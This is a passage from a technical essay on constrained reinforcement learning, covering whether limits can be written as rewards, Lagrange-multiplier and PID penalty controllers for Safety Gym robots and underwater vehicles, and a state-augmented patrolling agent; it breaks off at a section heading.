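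A limit violates independence, not completeness, so the existence of incomparable values doesn't directly show that a limit can count as a goal. Incomparable values do help explain why designers like limits. Someone who can't say how many late parcels are worth one collision may still be able to say that ten collisions are too many, although solving the problem produces an exchange rate anyway, the multiplier. Abel and colleagues' other objection is more relevant, because it is that independence also excludes the aversion to risk seen in the Allais paradox. In that paradox, people who choose a certain prize over a larger but uncertain one often switch when both options carry the same added chance of winning nothing. If those people have coherent goals, violating independence can't be enough to disqualify a limit.

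A similar dispute concerns intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues argued that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities, and that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that no set of weights can produce some trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argued that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, rather than the reverse, because it is a list of length one.

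The objection about trade-offs is strongest for agents that must act deterministically. The trade-offs that weights miss lie in dents in the frontier of what the agent can achieve. If the agent may randomize, the frontier of expected totals has no dents, and weights fail only through ties, as they did in the two-state problem. Vamplew and colleagues also note that an animal's salt intake depends on separate signals from its taste receptors, gut and blood. This is evidence of several signals, but the brain may still combine them into one value when it acts.

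I find their argument about changing priorities more persuasive for limits. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost at once when someone changes the priorities, whereas an agent that has only seen the sum of the rewards doesn't know enough about each one to do so. A factory faces such a change if its carbon budget shrinks next year.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single reward of the usual kind can express some multi-objective tasks, some risk-averse tasks, and some "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. These results are compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem. The disagreement is over whether to call such tasks goals.

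### A reward that changes during learning

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues defended reward in another way in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021). In a convex MDP, the agent minimizes a convex function f of its occupancy measure ν, the list of time shares from the two-state problem. Ordinary reward maximization is the case where f is linear, and CMDPs are another special case.

Suppose a cleaning robot should divide its time evenly between two rooms. A fixed reward for being in each room either favours one room or makes every split equally good. But a reward that is always higher in the room where the robot has spent less time so far would keep bringing it back toward an even split.

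The general method rests on a fact about convex functions, known as Fenchel duality:

f(ν) = max over w of [ w·ν − f*(w) ],

where w is a list of prices, one for each state and action, and f* is a function of the prices alone. Minimizing f then becomes a game like the one over λ, in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the prices. As long as the prices stay put, the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −w. The second player then changes the prices in response to how the agent spends its time, and the average of the policies approaches the solution.

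This supports Szepesvári's view that methods for a single reward remain useful, but the narrow reading of the hypothesis fails, because Zahavy and colleagues show that no fixed reward can express these goals in general. The goal is in the rule that rewrites the reward, and in a CMDP that rule needs the limit and the current cost as inputs. Reward is enough if a feedback loop surrounds the maximizer. If the loop stops when training ends, the last reward it produced is just another fixed weighting.

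### Choices that depend on what didn't happen

A limit on an average can also make a plan look wrong halfway through. Haviv gave the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through its numbers.

The agent starts in a state x and must spend at most 12.5 percent of its time, on average, in bad states. With probability 0.5, it moves to a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between two options. Option a earns $10 a step and spends at most 5 percent of the time in bad states. Option b earns $20 a step and spends 10 percent of the time in bad states.

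For an agent that starts in y, option b is within the limit and gives twice the reward of option a. An agent that starts in x has to plan on a, because a plan to take b would average 15 percent (half of 20 plus half of 10) and break the limit. When it arrives in y, it is in the same position as an agent that started there, yet under the best plan from x it takes the option with the lower reward, which violates Bellman's principle.

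Chong and colleagues restore a form of the principle by revising the limit during the run. The unlucky half of the runs uses 20 percent, so the lucky half may use only 5 percent to keep the average at 12.5. Under this revised limit, option a is the best choice in y. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because an agent in y knows that it has escaped the bad region but still faces a tighter limit because of it.

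The revision can also loosen a limit so much that it has no effect. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person may spend at most 30 percent of the time broke, on average, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Losers who don't buy a yacht stay 10 percentage points under the limit. If one person in a hundred wins, the unused points of the 99 losers pass to the winner, whose revised limit is 30 + 99 × 10 = 1,020 percent, far above the possible maximum of 100. They find that whenever the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best plan has the winner squander everything.

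The cause is the same as in the counterexample to independence. What happens on one side of a coin toss changes the best choice on the other side.

Haviv recommended limits on each run instead. If every run must respect the limit, a plan meets it from the start exactly when it meets it from every state the agent can reach, so the plan never needs revising. The lottery winner can no longer squander the money. But Haviv's own example then has no solution, because half of all runs end up at 20 percent whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues answer that a limit should cover only what decisions can affect. If the designer drops the limit for the region that the agent can neither avoid nor leave, the agent in y takes option b, as Haviv thought it should.

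*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) shows that, for long-run averages, the two kinds of limit are equivalent in certain classes of problems but different in many others. Roughly, if no random event has a permanent effect, good and bad stretches even out within one long run, and the average of that run approaches the expected average. A heating system that runs for decades of winters comes close to this. The two limits differ in the lottery and in Haviv's example because one random event determines the whole outcome.

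### What remains when every run must comply

Limits on each run remove the conflict with Bellman's principle, but the resulting preferences still don't satisfy all five axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a preference they call "Safety First", in which any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than no chance. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a run that exceeds its limit. A guaranteed reward of 2 then ranks above a guaranteed reward of 1, and both rank above a violation. But a reward of 2 with even a tiny chance of a violation ranks below the guaranteed reward of 1, so continuity fails as it did before.

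The ranking can still satisfy independence, provided it also distinguishes between unsafe plans. If all unsafe plans were equally bad, mixing each of two safe plans with the same chance of a violation would make them equally bad, even if one had been better than the other. Shakerinava and colleagues avoid this by comparing plans first by their probability of staying safe, then by reward if those probabilities are equal. They call this a lexicographic order, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

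Continuity fails because no amount of reward can make up for exceeding a limit. Independence fails because the limit applies to an average, so a run below it can offset a run above it. The failure of independence, not of continuity, makes the agent randomize and makes its policy depend on the starting probabilities, as in the two-state problem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under a lexicographic order, in finite problems with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

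An agent that maximizes a fixed reward can often imitate the lexicographic agent. With a penalty of 1,000 for a violation, it accepts an extra 0.1 percent risk of violation only for a reward gain of more than 1. If its environment contains no such trade, it behaves as if safety came first. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In a new environment with smaller risks or larger gains, the same penalty may be too low.

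A lexicographic order isn't quite a limit either, since the agent gets credit for every reduction in risk until the risk is zero. If the available actions all differ even slightly in risk, reward never affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such an order suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

Unlike a limit on the average, a limit on the total cost of each run requires memory. If ten bumps are allowed, the best action after nine can differ from the best action after two. The designer therefore has to add the running total to what the agent observes, a technique known as state augmentation.

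In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) gave simulated robots a running record of this kind and limited the expected excess over the budget instead of the expected cost. A run that stays under budget has an excess of zero, not a negative one, so it can't make up for a run that goes over. If the expected excess were zero, no run would go over.

In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, one version of the agent had an ordinary limit on its average cost. Its mean cost stayed just under the budget, but it often went over, sometimes to more than double the budget. The version with a limit on the excess brought the expected excess close to zero and gave up relatively little reward. The budget is also an input to the trained policy, so an operator can change it without retraining the agent.

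The record lets a trained agent do part of what a regulator does. If the floor is slippery, the running total rises faster, and the policy can respond by driving more carefully for the rest of the run, even though the multiplier is now fixed.

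## Simulated robots whose penalty is set by a controller

Finding a good value for the multiplier is itself a control problem, which Stooke and colleagues studied with simulated robots. They treated the cost limit as a set point and the multiplier as the correction, like a heater's power. They replaced the usual rule for updating the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type widely used in industry.

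### Robots, hazards and cost limits

The robots come from Safety Gym, a set of test tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI published in 2019. They range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each robot moves around an open arena for 1,000 steps. It earns a small reward for moving toward a goal and a large one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere.

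Each run places hazards in new random positions, often between the robot and the goal. Touching one adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, so training a robot only for reward doesn't teach it to go around hazards. The robot senses the hazards and the goal through a coarse simulated lidar.

The limit applies to the average total cost of a run. Stooke and colleagues set it at 25 for the point robot, 50 for a car, and between 50 and 200 for Doggo, depending on the task. The same learning algorithm went far over these limits without a penalty on cost. An ordinary CMDP limits only the cost of the policy that solves it, but Stooke and colleagues also wanted the average cost to stay within the limit throughout training, because a physical robot would wear itself out or damage its surroundings while it learned.

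### Three earlier methods

Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization in 2017. It improves the policy in small steps and keeps each step close to the limit by using a bound on how much the returns of two similar policies can differ. Each step requires a slow search for an acceptable change. According to Stooke and colleagues, simpler methods with a multiplier did as well or better in Safety Gym.

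In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) present an algorithm that gives the agent the reward r − λc at each step and slowly adjusts the weight λ until the agent meets the limit. They tested it on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25 percent, and compared it with agents whose λ was fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100.

No single weight suited all six robots. With a weight of 0.1, a swimming robot used 32.8 percent torque, over the limit, while a two-legged walker used only 13.6 percent and a running robot called HalfCheetah earned almost no reward. The adjusted multiplier brought HalfCheetah to 26.7 percent torque, slightly over the limit, with a reward of 1,547. The walker used 24.6 percent torque and earned 3,364 with no penalty, but used 25.2 percent and earned 592 with the adjusted multiplier. The best weight for the walker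 was probably close to zero, and the method did not find it. The comparison is also weak evidence about well-chosen fixed weights, since Tessler and colleagues tried none between 0.00001 and 0.1.

Stooke and colleagues set out to improve a method that adds a multiplier, λ, to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Their version estimates future reward and future cost separately and uses λ to set the balance between them. Because the estimates are separate, neither becomes outdated when λ changes quickly.

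### Why the usual update overshoots

In each iteration of training, the robots try out the current policy, the algorithm measures the average cost J_C of a run, and the multiplier changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d)),

where d is the limit and K_I is a small positive number called the gain. If λ starts at zero and the maximum never comes into play, then after k iterations λ equals K_I times the sum of all k errors. This is the heater's running store from the first section, with the sign of the error reversed because the controller has to push the cost down.

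A penalty based on accumulated error responds late. While the cost is above the limit, every iteration adds to the total, even if the cost is already falling. The total stops growing only when the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty is highest just when no further reduction is needed. The penalty then drives the cost below the limit, and the total shrinks until the penalty is too weak to hold the cost down.

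A simplified model puts numbers on this. Suppose that learning for reward alone raises a robot's cost by 10 per iteration, and that each unit of λ lowers it by 10, so the cost stays constant when λ is 1. The limit is 25, the gain is 0.01, and training starts with a cost of 40 and λ at 1. If we treat the iterations as continuous time, the cost and λ follow a cycle of about 20 iterations:

| Iteration | Cost | λ |
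|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.00 |

The cost peaks at iteration 0 and λ peaks at iteration 5, a quarter of a cycle later, which engineers call a 90-degree lag. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag when they trained Doggo with the usual update and a limit of 200.

Their general analysis starts from work by Platt and Barr, who showed in 1988 that this kind of update behaves like a weight on a spring. If x stands for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the cost minus the limit, and α for the gain, then

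ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0,

where each dot is a rate of change over training and ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The last term is the spring, which pulls the cost back to the limit. The middle term is friction, and its strength A depends on how sharply the reward and cost curve as the parameters change. With plenty of friction the system settles, and with little it keeps swinging. In the simplified model there is no friction, so the cycle never dies out.

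### The proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the accumulated error. In each iteration their rule computes

Δ = J_C − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the present error, the integral term K_I I to past errors, and the derivative term K_D D to a rising cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

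Suppose the limit is 25 and the measured costs in three iterations are 40, 30 and 20. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and no derivative term, the rules give these penalties:

| Iteration | Cost | Error Δ | Store I | λ, integral only | λ, proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The integral-only rule sets the same penalty whether the cost is 20 or 40. The combined rule starts with a penalty eleven times as large and removes it once the cost is below the limit.

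The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost rises from 20 to 24 in a fourth iteration, it is still under the limit, and the combined rule sets λ at only 0.04. A derivative term with a gain of 0.1 adds 0.4 because the cost rose by 4. The term ignores falling costs, so it never lowers the penalty.

The integral term is still necessary, for the same reason as in the heated room. When the cost is steady at the limit, the other two terms are zero, so only the integral term can supply the penalty that keeps the cost there.

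In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction. This addition is never negative, so it can only damp the swings. In the simplified model, a proportional gain of 0.1 brings the cost from 40 down to the limit of 25 in about three iterations. The cost then dips to about 24 and climbs back toward the limit without crossing it again.

### What the controller changed

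With the usual penalty update, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried. Raising the integral gain made the swings smaller and faster until they vanished, but the robots then collected less reward. At a gain of 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, which left the robots little opportunity to learn the task.

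Adding the proportional term damped the oscillation without this loss. In a difficult Doggo task with a limit of 50, it removed most of the oscillation at integral gains above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high at gains up to about 0.1. An engineer could therefore misjudge the integral gain by a factor of several hundred and still get a usable result.

To compare whole training runs, Stooke and colleagues added up how far the average cost exceeded the limit in each iteration. Iterations below the limit counted as zero, so they couldn't offset the violations. Adding the proportional term improved results on this measure in all four tasks they examined, across a wide range of gains. In the difficult Doggo task, it also combined high reward with few violations to a degree that the integral-only rule did not reach at any gain they tested. Each result is an average over only four runs,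 but the pattern is the same for the point, car and Doggo robots.

One test of the derivative term was to raise the limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With the derivative term, the cost rose gradually toward the new limit and overshot it less. A gradual rise gives a robot's supervisor more time to intervene.

Another experiment multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1. This doesn't change the best constrained policy, but the penalty multiplier needed to produce it grows or shrinks by the same factor. With fixed gains, the controller still moves the multiplier toward its new value, although at ten times the reward it was still rising when training ended. Stooke and colleagues solved this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's, which made training look almost the same at all three scales.

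### How fast the multiplier should move

Proofs that multiplier methods converge usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Tessler and colleagues, for example, assume that the multiplier's step size shrinks toward zero relative to the policy's. The multiplier then stays nearly constant while the policy adapts to it. Stooke and colleagues object that with a slow multiplier, a robot may break the limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect.

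Szepesvári's more basic objection, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, is that the policy may never settle. His example has one state and two actions. The agent takes the first action with probability x, which lowers its reward by x, and the limit requires x to be at least 1/2. The best x is 0 when λ is below 1, and 1 when λ is above 1.

He simulated this problem with two step sizes that shrink over time, 1/k and the larger 1/√k, where k counts the updates. When the multiplier had the smaller steps, it converged to the correct value of 1, but x kept swinging between 0 and 1. When the policy had the smaller steps, x converged to 1/2, but the multiplier did not converge.

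The proofs and the simulation are compatible, because proofs of this kind assume that the policy's resting point moves smoothly as the multiplier changes. In Szepesvári's problem, the resting point jumps from 0 to 1 as λ crosses 1. An entropy bonus like the one in the two-state problem would remove the jump, and a slow multiplier could work. Tessler and colleagues also prove convergence only to a policy that meets the limit, not necessarily to the best policy, and only if every local minimum of the cost meets the limit too.

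The spring equation suggests a different remedy. In continuous time, and ignoring the bounds on x, the usual update for Szepesvári's problem gives

ẍ + α(x − 1/2) = 0,

which has no friction and swings forever. A proportional term of strength β turns this into

ẍ + βẋ + α(x − 1/2) = 0,

and the swings die out for any positive β. Szepesvári mentions that optimization researchers often stabilize such problems with a small extra penalty on violations. Stooke and colleagues show that the classic version of this penalty adds the same friction as their proportional term, along with a further term that can work against it.

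Neither side has settled the question for large neural networks. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the fast multiplier he recommends, and its oscillations and slow convergence worried him even in such a small example. Stooke and colleagues hope that control theory will eventually relax the requirement for a slow multiplier, but they don't prove that it can.

### Newer controllers

A PID rule has three gains to tune, and values that suit one robot can fail on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses active disturbance rejection control. This method estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything the controller doesn't model, including measurement noise and changes in the policy, and cancels it. The controller's target starts at the robot's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit,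 which avoids an abrupt correction in the first iterations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual update and the PID rule are special cases of theirs. They report up to 74 percent fewer violations, 89 percent smaller ones and 67 percent lower average costs. The gains vary a lot between learning algorithms and tasks, as the share of training spent over the limit shows:

| Algorithm and task | Usual update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
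|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TD3, car pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| PPO, race car driving to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| DDPG, race car driving to a goal | 71% | 72% | 68% |

TD3 and DDPG are learning algorithms that reuse old experience. Much of the improvement seems to come from the gliding target. In one test with the race car, the full method was over the limit for 33 percent of training, compared with 65 percent without the glide and 79 percent for PID.

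For a fixed policy, the exact multiplier is zero below the limit and as large as the designer allows above it, like the opponent's choice in the first section. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with a smooth curve that depends on the average cost and on a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high penalized reward. The algorithm computes the multiplier afresh from each batch of runs, so it doesn't accumulate anything.

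If every run has the same cost c, the formula reduces to λ = β(2c − d), or zero if that is negative, where d is the limit and β sets the strength of the response. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, the penalty is zero up to a cost of 12.5 and reaches 1.5 at a cost of 20. With the usual penalty update, 39 percent of training updates were over the limit on a four-legged robot and 42 percent on a two-legged walker. The method reduced these shares to 7 and 13 percent.

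This is close to proportional control with the set point moved to half the limit, and it shares the weakness of the heater without a store, because the cost settles wherever the penalty balances the reward. On five robots with a limit of 25, the PPO version ended with average costs between 14 and 20, although the usual update also finished well below the limit on some of them. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the exact constrained optimum for one value of β, but calculating it requires the optimal multiplier, just as the engineer had to know that the room needed 10 units of heat.

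Noise is a separate problem, because a rule that adds up measured errors also adds up the errors of measurement. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, split the multiplier into a stored value u and the penalty that the learner actually faces, which is

max(0, u + ρc),

where c is the measured cost minus the limit and ρ is a gain. The stored value then moves only part of the way toward this penalty in each iteration. When the cost is far enough below the limit, the penalty is zero and the store drains, and once it is empty, small fluctuations below the limit have no effect. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on optimization, resource allocation and fair ranking, so how well it would work for robots is an open question.

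### A power budget for underwater vehicles

These methods are attractive in robotics partly because an engineer can state a limit in physical units. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave three simulated underwater vehicles a budget in watts for average thruster power and used the ordinary integral update. The vehicles had to hold a position or follow a circle, a spiral or a figure eight. In all 12 combinations of vehicle and task, the agents with a budget used 14 to 65 percent less power than agents trained only for the task.

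The agents with a fixed bonus for gentle actions did worse, and some used more power than agents with no such bonus. When a vehicle with tilting propellers had to hold its position, the fixed bonus raised its power from 1,908 to 2,029 watts and cut its success rate from 71 to 18 percent. The budget reduced its power to 751 watts with a success rate of 56 percent. Wang and colleagues credit the adaptive multiplier for the difference, but the two methods also act on different quantities. The fixed bonus depends on the size of the commands sent to the thrusters, while the budget applies to the power the thrusters draw. Testing a fixed penalty per watt would have separated the two effects.

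Wang and colleagues write that the multiplier changes how an engineer selects a balance between power and accuracy, but not which balances are reachable. On this view, the limit is mainly a better way to find the penalty weight. The engineer chooses the wattage, and training searches for the weight that produces it.

### Regulating training and regulating operation

All these controllers do regulate something. They measure the average cost, compare it with a set point and push back against the difference. In an ordinary heating system the controller acts on a room. Here it acts on a learning algorithm, as Stooke and colleagues make explicit when they write training as a feedback system:

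θₖ₊₁ = F(θₖ, λₖ),

where θₖ is the policy's parameters in iteration k and F is one round of learning. The cost of the current policy is the measured value, and λ is the control input. The disturbance comes largely from the learner itself, which keeps finding new ways to earn reward that also raise the cost.

The controller in the Safety Gym experiments also acted less often than a thermostat, which measures the temperature of one room from moment to moment. It acted once per iteration, after 104 copies of the arena had each run for 128 steps, or about 13,000 steps in all. It influenced how a robot responded to a particular hazard only through the policy that emerged from many such iterations.

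When training ends, the algorithm returns the policy and discards the controller. For each underwater vehicle and task, the network trained with a power budget has the same number of parameters as the networks trained without one, and when Wang and colleagues ran them on a small onboard computer, the budget added no computation. The network's inputs are the vehicle's position, motion and task, but not the power it has used. If weeds in a propeller doubled the power needed for the same thrust, the inputs might show that the vehicle was moving more slowly, but not that it was over budget.

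Suppose similarly that a Safety Gym robot has learned to keep its average cost at 25, and that a slippery floor then doubles it to 50. If the controller were still running with the gains used above, it would raise λ by 2.75 in the next iteration and by 0.25 in each later iteration while the error lasted. The higher λ would change the robot's behaviour only if learning also continued, or if the policy took λ as an input, as it does for agents whose multipliers keep running after training.

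Good control during training still affects the finished robot, because the robot keeps the policy it had when training stopped. In the simplified model, the cost swings between 10 and 40, so stopping at the wrong moment produces a robot with a cost of 40. Damping the swings makes the result depend less on when training stops, but it doesn't make every run comply. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated finished policies on a swimming robot, the ones trained with PID violated the limit in 28 or 38 percent of cases, depending on the learning algorithm, and the ones trained with disturbance rejection did so in 14 or 12 percent.

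Training on varied conditions gives some protection. Since the hazards move between runs, a Safety Gym robot has to learn to react to what its lidar detects, so it can cope with arrangements it has never met. This covers changes of the kind it saw in training, and the 2026 papers offer little evidence about other kinds. Wang and colleagues leave physical vehicles and settings with many disturbances to future work, and Zhang and colleagues leave real robots. Stooke and colleagues tested a change of limit, but only while the robots were still learning.

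A controller can also work on the timescale of a single run. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared two ways of enforcing energy budgets on the base stations of a simulated mobile network, which also had limits on how often phones could switch between stations. In one, multipliers change between training episodes and stay constant within each. In the other, each station keeps a queue,

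Z ← max(0, Z + energy used − allowance),

which it updates at every time step. The queue serves as the price of energy during training, and the policy also sees it as an input. So it keeps accumulating the station's overspending in operation, and the policy can respond by switching the station off more often.

This restores feedback during use, but also brings the delay of integral control. Jeong and colleagues analyse a simple controller that keeps a station on until its queue exceeds the benefit of serving users. If the station uses 1 unit of energy per step, its allowance is 0.5 and the benefit is worth 10, the queue takes 20 steps to reach 10. By then the station has used 20 units instead of the 10 it was allowed. Neither the queues nor the multipliers guarantee that a station stays within its total budget, so they add a separate rule that forces it off when it has too little energy left.

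### Answers to the four questions

In Safety Gym, an agent gets no credit for lowering its cost further once it is below the limit, but the controllers only approximate this. An accumulated penalty can persist after the cost falls below the limit, and the derivative term and the method of Yu and colleagues penalize some costs within the limit.

Nothing corrects the average cost in operation unless learning continues or the policy receives some signal of how much cost it has run up.

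During training, a robot can accept a collision if the reward outweighs the current penalty, but the controller keeps raising the penalty while the robot remains over the limit, so more reward can't outweigh it indefinitely. The trained robot can still exceed the limit in single runs if other runs stay far enough below it to compensate.

A fixed reward could often produce much the same final policy if someone already knew the right penalty weight and the best policy did not need to randomize between actions. It would be a poor substitute for the controller during training, because the weight that keeps a half-trained robot within its limit changes as the robot learns.

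## A patrolling agent that keeps adjusting its priorities

In the robot experiments, the controller that set the penalty stopped when training ended. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that keeps updating its penalty multipliers in operation. Its policy takes the multipliers as an input, so a change in a multiplier changes what the agent does next without further learning.

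In the main example, an agent patrols between a base, R₀, and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

A memoryless agent solves this by tossing a fair coin at every step, so it spends a third of its time in each place. An agent with memory doesn't need the coin, because it can repeat the round R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ forever.

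Fixed weights do neither. Suppose a step at the base earns 1, and a step in R₁ or R₂ earns λ₁ or λ₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most it can, so the regions share the other half and at least one gets too little.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the agent goes to R₁ and never leaves.
- If λ₂ is above 1 and above λ₁, it does the same in R₂.
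- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal.

The weights in the last case are the correct multipliers, but as in the two-state problem, they don't identify the policy.

### Multipliers as part of the state

The remedy separates learning what to do at each set of prices from deciding what the prices should be. In training, the algorithm draws values for the multipliers, holds them still, and rewards each step with

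r₀ + λ₁(r₁ − c₁) + λ₂(r₂ − c₂),

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are 1 when the agent is in that place and 0 otherwise, and c₁ and c₂ are the required shares of a third. Any standard reinforcement learning method can do this. The result is one policy that takes the agent's location and the multipliers as inputs, and gives the best behaviour for each combination of weights.

In operation, the multipliers start at zero and time runs in epochs of T₀ steps. The agent follows the policy for the current multipliers for one epoch and measures the share of time xᵢ that it spent in each region. It then updates

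λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(xᵢ − cᵢ)),

where η is the step size. This is the integral control of the previous section, with a floor in place of a ceiling.

A short calculation shows how the pieces work together. With η = 0.5, an epoch away from a region raises its multiplier by 0.17, an epoch spent half there lowers it by 0.08, and a full epoch there lowers it by 0.33. If we ignore the steps spent travelling between regions, the agent can settle into this cycle:

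| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Behaviour | Share in R₀ | Share in R₁ | Share in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.88 | stays in R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.04 | stays in R₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | alternates R₀ and R₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 | alternates R₀ and R₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.79 | alternates R₀ and R₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.96 | alternates R₀ and R₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
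| Average | | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After the sixth epoch, the multipliers return to their initial values. None of the four behaviours in the table solves the problem on its own, and the agent leaves one region unvisited in every epoch, but its average over the cycle meets the constraints exactly.

The multiplier adds up past errors, as it did for the robots, and here that makes it a record of missed time. If the cut-off at zero never applies, then after t steps

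λᵢ = (η/T₀) × (cᵢt − steps spent in region i).

The bracket is the number of steps by which the agent is behind. With η = 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps, each missing step adds 0.05 to the multiplier, so when the agent is about 20 steps behind, the multiplier reaches 1 and the agent settles in the region. The agent never quite catches up, but a deficit of 20 steps is 2 percent of a patrol of 1,000 steps and only 0.02 percent of one of 100,000. The cut-off at zero limits how much extra time in a region can count toward later requirements.

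The required shares have no effect on the trained policy, as is true with any fixed multiplier. They affect only how the multipliers are updated during operation, so an operator could raise the requirement for R₁ from a third to 40 percent by changing one number, as long as the multipliers stay in the range that training covered.

### A guarantee for the run but not for the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every limit in the long run with probability one. The expected long-run reward is at least

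P* − ηB²/2,

where P* is the best reward that any policy can earn within the limits, and B is a bound on how far the measured quantities can be from their limits in one step. The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements with room to spare. It also assumes that an epoch gives an unbiased measurement of a policy's long-run averages.

The proof that the agent meets the limits is by contradiction. If a region stayed short of its requirement by some fixed fraction, its multiplier would grow forever. But large multipliers lead the agent to choose policies that exceed the requirements, which brings the multipliers back down. The multipliers therefore stay bounded with high probability, so the total shortfall is bounded too, and its average over time goes to zero.

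The bound on the reward can be loose. The theorem defines B for each limit separately, but the proof uses it as a bound on all the deviations together, which gives a B² of 5/9 for the patrol. With η = 0.5, the guaranteed reward can then be 0.14 below the best possible 0.33. A step size of 0.01 reduces this gap to 0.003 but slows the correction, because each missing step then adds only 0.001 to the multiplier. The agent falls about 1,000 steps behind before it settles in a region.

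The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good policy at any particular moment. If the updates stopped in the first epoch of the table, the agent would stay in R₁ forever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging the policies from all epochs instead, but note that this would require storing every set of parameters. Averaging the action probabilities also gives the wrong mixture. If half the policies stay in R₁ and half alternate between R₀ and R₁, the average time in R₁ should be 75 percent, but an agent that uses the averaged probabilities spends 67 percent of its time there.

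### The patrol in simulation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the three-state patrol for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps with η = 0.5. When the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 in epoch 989, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ jumped from 0 to 1. The agent spent an average of a third of its time in R₁ over the whole run, but not a third in any of the epochs they plotted.

The paper compares the augmented agent with an ordinary primal-dual method, which has a single policy and retrains it a little after every epoch. Averaged over 400,000 epochs, this method also met the limits, but it reacted late. The multiplier for R₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, and the policy switched at about epoch 390,000, some 80,000 steps later. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the agent fell further behind. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the primal-dual method's multiplier had a step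 size 200 times smaller, which slowed the cycle. Some delay is unavoidable, though, because at every switch the method has to relearn a behaviour that the augmented agent already has.

In the second experiment, a larger patrol, the agent moved around a square of 10 by 10 units with four regions, where it had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. After a million training iterations with fixed multipliers, the agent headed for whichever region had the highest multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then updated the multipliers after every step, with a step size of 0.01, in 100 runs of 200,000 steps each. All 100 runs met all four requirements, most of them comfortably.

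This supports the claim about limits but doesn't test the claim about reward. The four requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and there was no other reward to earn in the remaining half. The limits also held even though updating after every step departs from the theorem's assumption about unbiased measurements.

### What happens when the world changes

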